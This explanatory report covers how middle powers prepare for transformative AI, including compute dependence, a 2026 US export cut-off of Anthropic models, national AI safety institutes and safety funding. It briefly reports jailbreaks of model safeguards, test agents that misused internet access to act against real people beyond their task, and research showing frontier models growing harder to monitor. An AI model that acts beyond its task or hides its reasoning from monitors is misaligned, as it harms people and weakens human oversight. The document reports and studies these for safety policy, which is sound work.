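# How countries and regions prepare for transformative AI: institutions, cooperation and investment

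## What are countries preparing for, and what do they depend on?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power between states about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A handful of companies in the United States and China build the systems that come closest to it. In almost every other country, firms will buy these systems or compete against firms that do, ministries and hospitals will come to rely on them, and criminals will use them to attack the country's networks. Governments outside the two leading countries have therefore begun to ask what they can do in advance, because they cannot order the leading developers to change course.

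A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run such models, and analysts often count it in "H100 equivalents", after a chip from the American company Nvidia. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. A middle power is a country or bloc with real industrial, financial or diplomatic weight that does not build frontier models. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation's September 2026 call for research proposals, includes the UK, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union among its examples. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry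 and colleagues, 2025) calls much the same group "AI bridge powers".

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND Europe, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. OpenAI's definition arguably includes physical labour too, so two experts can agree about what machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Some researchers watch for a narrower milestone, the point at which AI can do the work of AI researchers. The RAND Europe study suggests that AI might master AI research first, then the rest of science, then most office work and finally physical jobs. This order matters more to governments than the label, because AI that improves other AI could bring the later milestones sooner.

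### The changes governments have in mind

Economic growth depends partly on the number of workers, and machines that could do all of their work more cheaply would remove that limit. Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. Among the estimates that Negele and colleagues collect, Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while other forecasters expect growth well above 10 per cent a year. A country without its own frontier developer also risks losing the gains to other countries. Abecassis and colleagues describe a world in which the profits of automation flow abroad while unemployment rises at home and strains social safety nets.

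Misuse is a more immediate concern. People could use advanced systems to build biological or cyber weapons that are very hard to defend against. Humans could also lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended, which the Astralis Foundation thinks could lead to permanent disempowerment or even extinction. Both dangers can cross borders, so a country can be harmed by a model that none of its citizens ever used.

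AI could also shift power between states. If most economies ran on foreign AI, the countries that produced it could decide who received it and on what terms. Some researchers reviewed by Negele and colleagues go further and argue that automated weapons research could give one state a decisive military lead. They compare this to the First Gulf War, when a technologically superior coalition overwhelmed what was then the world's fourth-largest army. Negele and colleagues caution that most inventions have not shifted military advantage suddenly. Power could also shift within states, towards whichever company or small group controlled the AI systems.

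### When it might happen

Negele and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with a real chance of an earlier date. They consider this plausible enough that European governments should plan for it, but they do not call AGI likely on any particular timeline.

The forecasts behind that window vary widely. Leaders of AI companies tend to say two to five years, though they have products to sell and investors to attract. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence about a 25 per cent chance by the early 2030s and 50 per cent by the 2040s. In 2020, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was about fifty years away; by late 2024, it was 2031. A 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI found that forecasts also differed by method. Those built on explicit mathematical models together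 gave roughly an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median in the 2080s. Those based on expert judgement gave about 25 per cent by 2030, with a median in the mid-2040s. Sceptics think that AGI may need several new scientific paradigms, a view the RAND Europe paper does not dismiss.

Much of this evidence predates the systems of 2025 and 2026, and more recent statements tend to give earlier dates. By September 2026 the Astralis Foundation was assuming that AI able to automate AI research would probably exist within a decade, with "a serious possibility" of a much earlier date. Automated AI research is an earlier milestone than AGI as RAND Europe defines it, so this is not quite a revision of the RAND Europe window. The Foundation is also a funder explaining why its subject is urgent. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an October analysis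 for the Carnegie Endowment, declines to pick a date and treats the speed of progress as one of two unknowns that a government has to plan around. The other is the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives.

In a 2025 speech, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU settled its current budget, the Commission thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. She now expected it in 2026. Whether or not she is right, a seven-year budget is slow to adjust when forecasts change this quickly.

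### Who holds the compute, the money and the people

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025 was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 5 per cent in the EU. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's count of the large chip clusters it knew about in May 2025, which seems to have captured only a small part of what exists. The memo's chart, from October 2025, shows 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These add up to about 1.4 million, whereas Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million.

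A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to trace chips, finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026. About 10 per cent was in China, including the chips China makes itself. The lower Chinese figure does not show that China's share has fallen, because the two estimates use different methods, and smuggling makes any Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will still hold about 5 per cent of AI compute in 2031, with 15 per cent in China and 11 per cent in the rest of the world outside the United States.

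Counting compute by location also overstates how much a country controls. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A data centre in Europe or India may well belong to one of these companies, which have to follow American law.

Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. In 2026, Epoch AI described worldwide capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year. By comparison, the EU has committed a little over €20 billion to public AI computing over several years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the new computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, if a country buys the same amount two years in a row, its share of new capacity falls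 by more than half.

The leading models come from the countries with the most chips. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to an August 2026 chart by the writer Poleg based on Epoch AI's data. Negele and colleagues estimate that European developers were six to twelve months behind the frontier at the end of 2025.

Talent is less of an exception than it first appears. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who work elsewhere, such as a Canadian or French scientist at a Californian company. It therefore measures whom these countries might persuade to come home, which is much weaker than employing them. Negele and colleagues find that little of the top talent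 works in Europe now.

The United States also depends on other economies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. This dependence gives bargaining power only to those smaller economies that have part of the supply chain.

### Dependency or weakness

According to Abecassis and colleagues, a country without frontier models must choose between two forms of vulnerability. It can adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent on them. The supplier's government can then threaten to degrade or end the service, keep the best capabilities for its own side, copy sensitive data, or impose worse terms of trade. The systems also come with the supplier's values built in. Or the country can limit its use of foreign systems and fall behind its rivals in productivity, science and military operations. The gap widens further if AI speeds up AI development.

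Depending on an AI supplier is a bigger problem in public services, according to the paper. A private firm that dislikes its supplier can look for another, but citizens cannot choose a different tax office or, in most cases, a different school system, so they cannot avoid the effects of a fault or a threat at the supplier's end.

In practice the choice is less stark. A government can buy closed models for routine office work, run open-weight models on its own machines for sensitive tasks, and keep some domestic developers in business. Abecassis and colleagues concede that following behind the frontier may be adequate for many commercial uses. They doubt that it will stay adequate, partly because security agencies in the leading countries may press developers to stop publishing models that could help with weapons. They want middle powers to build a frontier model together, a proposal that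 looks better the starker the alternatives seem. Negele and colleagues describe a nearly identical dilemma for the EU, between deep dependence and marginalisation, but this is not independent confirmation, because Maximilian Negele and Lucia Velasco signed both documents.

When both papers appeared, in late 2025, a sudden cut-off by the United States was still a hypothetical.

### The June 2026 cut-off

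In early April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before other companies released equally capable models, which Anthropic expected within six to twelve months. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times source cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to get access too. Governments with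 no frontier developer of their own must have seen this as a workable arrangement.

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and the US government learned of it.

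At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

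Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

The legal form of the order matters for any country that buys AI as an online service. The Commerce Department used a letter telling one company that it needed a licence for particular exports, which is quick because it requires no new regulation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds it new that the department treated an AI model as a controlled technology and remote access to the model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export,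 and Congress was still considering a bill to give it authority to control remote access. One of the rules the letter relied on concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to all foreigners worldwide. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

People dispute how dangerous the jailbreak was, and most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. The company tested other models on the same task and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept allied users from a capability they could get from China. Critics also suspected a political motive, since the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models. Others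 had less sympathy for the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought a company that advertises its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Whatever the motive, the order had the same effect on allied users, such as a hospital in Lyon or a bank in Seoul.

Allied governments reacted within days. The European Commission first called for equal treatment (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive* (Jones, 2026) reported that by 15 June the Commission was citing the episode as proof that the EU needed technological autonomy. At the G7 summit in Evian, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to the German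 broadcaster DW. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, even though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

European politicians who agree on little else have demanded "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity that a country can use without another state's permission. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) names the French centrist Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella of the French far right and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right.

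The restrictions spread to OpenAI before they eased. On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. About 20 partners had access at first, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the technology site The Stack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limited release as a response to a government request and adds that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Winter-Levy instead writes that the government barred a public release. Also on 26 June, the Commerce Department let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again.

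The department withdrew the order on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests than before. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could get access. The company also promised designated US agencies earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

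The cut-off probably caused little lost work, because it lasted less than three weeks and users could fall back on models that were only slightly older. The damage would be greater if the best models were much further ahead of the alternatives, or if a country had already built them into its power grid or tax system. But in June the United States showed that it would cut off close allies without notice over a concern about one company's product, and that it could do so with a letter.

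### The other supplier

Chinese models are the obvious alternative, and many are open-weight, so a foreign government can run them on its own hardware. But China has its own export controls, which require companies to get a licence before exporting any technology on a government list. In 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, China added the kind of recommendation software that TikTok relies on to the list.

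A country that already runs a published Chinese model on its own machines could keep using it even if relations with China worsened. Its access to the next version is less certain, because the developer might decide not to publish it or the Chinese government might block its release.

China could not easily replace American hardware either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A government that switched to Chinese models would usually still have to run them on chips that the United States can restrict.

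## Which institutions does a government need at home?

Other governments could do little about the June cut-off once the United States had ordered it. How well they cope with the next shock depends partly on four jobs that a state can organise at home: finding out what the leading models can do, explaining this to ministers, setting and enforcing duties on companies, and running the response to an emergency. Britain is strong at the first two but has no law on frontier AI. The EU has such a law but a smaller budget for applying it.

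### How the UK tests a model

The UK founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers exempted it from many civil service rules on hiring and pay, and Negele and colleagues report that it assembled a team of leading AI researchers within three months. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff.

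The major frontier developers have signed access agreements that let staff at the AI Security Institute test new models before their public release. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the main subjects of the tests: cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. In a cyber test, for example, the staff set a target for an AI agent (a model that can carry out a long series of steps by itself) and give it the tools a real attacker would have. They run their tests on Inspect, free software that the institute wrote and that several other national institutes now use.

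The staff test safeguards by trying to get past them. They look for a "universal jailbreak", which works generally rather than for a single task. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that finding one took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute works with developers to strengthen these safeguards, so a company that opens its model to the testers gets skilled help in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

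The institute publishes some of its results. In April 2026, when most governments had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, it published an evaluation of how the model performed in simulated cyberattacks. Its Trends Report, first published in December 2025, summarises two years of testing and deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Other countries can read these publications for free. They can also test any open-weight model without permission once its developer has published it, though by then it is too late to stop the release.

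Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. Staff had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic, and the agents misused it in a small number of runs. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped, and by 1 October the institute could resume most of the work. A country that wants its own testing body therefore has to pay for secure facilities as well as researchers.

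### What testing cannot promise

A test before release shows how a model behaved under test conditions. Once companies deploy the model as an agent, they rely on monitoring. Usually a second AI system reviews the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, to block harmful actions in time.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI systems are getting harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's tests of unreleased frontier models to track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected when they warned of the problem in May. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The institute's *How AI systems are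 becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended.

Testing is still useful, since it is how the institute discovered the trend. But a good result is less reassuring than it was a year ago, and a government that uses a model in its tax office because the model tested well should plan for it to misbehave later.

### Advising ministers

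Test results are of little use if nobody in government can interpret them. The UK institute has a "strategic awareness team" that follows trends in AI and writes briefs for decision makers. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people across the institute and its parent department work on AI policy or on understanding where the technology is going, though they base this on informed guesses, not official numbers.

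In late November 2026, for example, a warning from the institute's technical staff reached the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and he acted on it within days. The institute wrote in a letter that it believed AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them on the current course, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published on 30 November, repeated its main conclusion to a committee of MPs the same day, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

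Continental Europe is less well equipped. France's institute, INESIA, is a consortium of existing bodies supervised jointly by the national security secretariat and the economics ministry. It can work on national security, but critics say that its budget is less stable than the UK institute's and that its members may work in isolation or compete with each other. Germany had no institute at the end of 2025, only separate groups of experts in the chancellery, several ministries and the federal cyber agency. Many of the German scientists who could have staffed one work in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes.

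The think tank Centre for Future Generations, which co-wrote the RAND Europe study, wants European governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay. Its *AI Preparedness* rates this among the six most urgent of its twenty proposals because the other nineteen also need in-house expertise. That seems right for small countries too. A dozen people who can read other institutes' results critically would cost far less than a testing laboratory and would do much of the advisory work.

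### Powers, money and staff

RAND Europe has publicised the funding gap between the two best-known European bodies by comparing €46 million for the EU AI Office with £100 million for the UK institute. These figures are the EU office's starting budget and the UK institute's initial funding in 2023, not annual budgets.

The UK figure is now out of date. DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years (£240 million in total) to continue its current operations. That is a small cut even before inflation. The November 2026 Budget then added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the government has not said how much will go to the institute.

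The UK institute now gets £60 million a year, about €68 million at the exchange rate RAND Europe used, which is more than the EU office's initial funding. The two budgets are only roughly comparable because the institutions do different work. The EU AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, and only one of its six units deals with AI safety. Others promote AI research, innovation and the use of AI in health care.

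The EU office has legal power under the EU's AI Act to demand information from the developers of the most capable models, evaluate those models and penalise companies that break the rules. Negele and colleagues call this mandate globally unique. They also find that the office recruits too slowly, because its hiring and pay are less flexible than the UK institute's. The office is also not allowed to work on defence or national security, which the member states have kept for themselves. This is a problem because the most worrying things a model can do are carry out cyberattacks and help with weapons.

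The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In October 2026 the UK institute named a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its technical partners, apparently the same organisation under another new name. The American centre cannot order companies to submit their models. An executive order signed around the start of June 2026 asks developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, but this is also voluntary, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). However, the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered the June cut-off, so American companies have good reason to agree to its requests.

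Elsewhere the institutes are mostly smaller and depend on cooperation. Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. South Korea opened one the same month inside a state research institute and planned for about 30 staff. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the science ministry, not the institute, has the power to investigate and fine companies. Singapore gave the role to a university centre set up in 2022 with S$50 million, and Japan placed its institute in a government agency for information technology. In January 2025, India announced a hub that distributes research among universities and other partners. None of these bodies can itself force a foreign developer to hand over an unreleased model.

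### Can an institute live on goodwill?

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the case against the voluntary approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026. The committee praises the UK institute's work but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Nothing guarantees that it will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute judges a model unsafe and its developer disagrees. The ten gaps the committee lists in the UK's arrangements include the lack of legal powers to see models, to require incident reports and to restrict or halt a deployment.

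In September the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Its access therefore depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the American government, and the companies may be more reliable.

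Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it has worked. Developers have submitted more than 30 models without being forced to, because they value the testing. A body that could punish them might also learn less, since companies would have their lawyers check everything they shared. The AI Security Institute seems to prefer the voluntary approach. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to work with companies to develop good practice that could later become formal standards.

 

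A better reply is that a British law might achieve little while the leading developers are beyond the reach of British courts. Parliament could make access for the institute a condition of selling a model in the UK. But if the US government told an American company to withhold the model, as it did in September, the company would probably obey and delay its British launch. The EU could make the same threat with more leverage because its market is much larger.

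Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest instead that the institute take on work that does not need early access. It could help British AI-testing firms, write the requirements for testing models used in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not replace early access, which gives a government time to warn its hospitals and banks.

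Relying on companies' goodwill therefore seems good enough for learning about models but a poor way to stop them. Companies still make promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development in early December 2026. A nonprofit foundation drafted the principles after a meeting hosted by King Charles, and they give the UK institute no new powers. Parliament would have to create a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a deployment inside the country. The government could have a separate regulator handle both and leave the institute to its testing.

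### How the institutes work together

Ten institutes share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. India and China are not members. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance document on how to evaluate AI systems.

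They have also run tests together. In one exercise, led by Singapore, they gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI system that graded the answers, so people had to check its grades. A later exercise in 2025 tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its organisers mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the results are weak evidence of which models are safe.

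Smaller countries can gain from joining the network, as the language exercise shows. A developer in California has limited reason to check how its model behaves in Swahili, and Kenya can check this better than Britain can. However, the network gives no member a right to see unreleased models. Members can still make separate deals. The UK institute agreed to share research with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

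Chatham House would like the network to do more in a crisis, by sharing information about threats and supporting cross-border rapid response teams. It concedes that the members did not design the network for political action. Because the United States is a member, the network would also be an awkward place to discuss an American cut-off.

### Who decides, and who is told

In late November 2026, a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions forced some of its services offline. Investigations were still under way at the end of the month, but Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. He also told MPs that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months.

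In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office sets out the response. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, asked the department for an expert-led review and had the country's most senior civil servant commission a rapid check of every ministry's cyber defences. The new Cabinet committee will deal with AI policy more broadly. Britain already has COBR, the emergency meetings at which ministers and officials coordinate the response in the first hours of a crisis.

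The government also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Operators of essential services such as health, energy and water would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the bill would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The EU already requires a first warning within 24 hours from important organisations in many sectors. The British bill may not cover a case like the November attack, because the government has promised only to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. The bill also would not fill the gap that the Commons committee found, because it would not require AI developers to report when their models misbehave.

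US President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. An allied government affected by another cut-off may now need contacts in both this task force and the Commerce Department, and its usual partners in science or trade ministries may not have them. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host emergency backchannels between governments and AI companies.

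Such contacts work better if people have used them before. In 2024 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents, in which officials and companies talked through an imagined attack. In January 2025 it published a guide, based on the exercises, on what information to share and with whom. Participation is voluntary, and the exercises predate the agents that caused the incidents of 2026.

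### Keeping services running

The NCSC has told Britain to be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. In 2017 malicious software spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England until a researcher happened to find a way to switch it off. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to put AI-powered defences into critical infrastructure, because human teams cannot keep pace with automated attacks. But the best defensive models come from the same few American companies, so governments that use them would depend on those companies for protection.

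Backups do not have this drawback. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of its most important state databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, so that the government could restore them after an attack at home. Households can have backups too. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disables their first. The advice is reasonable, but many of the people who rely most on the Department for Work and Pensions have little money to put in a second account.

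Losing access to a foreign AI model differs from a cyberattack because nobody has broken in and there is nothing to repair, so rules on reporting cyberattacks may not apply. The closest precedent is in finance, where the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has since January 2025 required banks and insurers to have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A government could require the same of its ministries, hospitals and power companies. Each would list the tasks that depend on a foreign model, choose a replacement, such as an open-weight model on its own machines, and decide which tasks staff would do by hand in the meantime.

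Testing the replacement matters most, because two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions, and a replacement that looks adequate may fail at the work. A hospital should try running for a day without any model from its main supplier, to find out what breaks while it can still switch the model back on.

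## How much public money goes to AI safety, and what does it buy?

A government that cannot control the leading developers can still pay for research that makes their systems safer. Alignment research studies how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. Governments also fund work on protecting hospitals from AI failures, detecting disinformation and proving that software is correct. Ministers tend to call all of this AI safety, so any spending total depends on which work it includes.

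General AI spending is also easily mistaken for safety spending. Canada's 2024 budget gave C$2 billion to AI computing and C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada to the country's AI minister. Of the C$50 million, C$27 million went to the research organisation CIFAR to run the institute's outside research programme, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). In June 2026 Canada promised the institute another C$50 million, which is meant to cover tracking risks and evaluating models as well as research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

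Britain has two main programmes. The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and foundations. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs high-risk research, runs the other, Safeguarded AI.

| Programme | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | First grants February 2026 | 60 alignment projects |
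| UK: Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Refocused May 2026 | Tools for proving that software and hardware are correct |
| UK: Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects | Announced 2024 | Protecting infrastructure and services from AI failures |
| UK: Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Opened March 2025 | AI security and misuse |
| Canada: CIFAR programme | C$27 million | First grants 2025 | Outside research on many AI risks |
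| Canada: expansion of the safety institute | C$50 million | Announced June 2026 | Research, risk tracking and model evaluations |
| Canada and Germany: LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Announced September 2026 | A non-profit developing safer AI |
| Singapore: university centre | S$50 million | Set up 2022 | Research, and the work of a national safety institute |

A full count would be higher. The EU supports research on trustworthy AI through its general research programme, Horizon Europe. The budgets of the Japanese and South Korean institutes cover research alongside other work, and Australia's institute contributes to the Alignment Project.

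Only part of the £27 million is public money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* attributes £5.6 million of it to OpenAI. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several foundations also contributed, so the taxpayers' share is less than £22 million.

LawZero, Safeguarded AI, the Alignment Project and the CIFAR programme together come to very roughly US$350 million over several years, and LawZero accounts for more than half. Worldwide capital spending on AI is almost $1 trillion a year, or US$350 million in a little over three hours. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, since most of their capital spending goes on chips and buildings, and they also employ their own safety researchers.

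Philanthropists fund some of the same work and some that governments neglect. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures expect to give about $10 million through their 2026 call for work on middle powers, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The money is for researchers, writers, builders and people who bring governments together, so little of it may reach technical alignment research. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, has over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Some of its grants pay for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

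### Why countries may underspend

Safety research is partly a public good, meaning that a country can benefit from it without paying for it. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, and €1 of safety research yields €4 of benefit, spread evenly among them. The world gains €3 overall, but a country that pays the €1 alone gets back only €0.40, so no country would do it. Two countries paying together would get back €0.80 for each €1 they spent, which is still a loss, but three would get back €1.20 and would have reason to pay.

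The members of a bloc of exactly three have a reason to stay, because if one left, the other two would stop paying and all three would lose the benefit. In a bloc of four, one member could leave and still collect its €0.40 while the others kept paying. Even a stable bloc would spend too little. If each extra euro of research achieves less than the one before, the bloc of three would stop spending once another €1 brought the world less than about €3.33, although the world would gain from further research until that figure fell to €1.

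The example assumes that researchers share their findings freely and, above all, that developers use them. If developers used only half the findings, each €1 would yield €2 of benefit and each country would get €0.20. A bloc would then need six members to gain more than it spends.

Real economies also differ in size. If spending returns four times its cost worldwide, a country needs a quarter of the benefit to justify paying alone. If benefits were proportional to economic size, the United States would be close to that threshold, the EU would fall short of it, and Canada and South Korea would be far below it.

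Countries may still pay if the money also benefits them at home. Canada put C$1 million into the Alignment Project, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that will each receive up to C$165,000 a year as part of it. Canada benefits from a shared programme while supporting its own researchers, which makes the contribution easier to defend to voters. But a joint fund that had to spend each member's money in that member's country would probably choose weaker projects than one that could spend it anywhere.

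### What the grants have produced

CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Davidson's examples include a system that helps civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, work on protecting vulnerable people who use companion chatbots, and a study by Toronto's Vector Institute of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. A hospital or school choosing a model could use that kind of study now.

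Little of this concerns losing control of advanced AI. The programme's directors planned from the start to focus on known and emerging risks before any longer-term threat to human survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). In March 2026 CIFAR gave a further C$1 million or so to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). These may be good projects, but the C$27 million total overstates the funding for risks from transformative AI.

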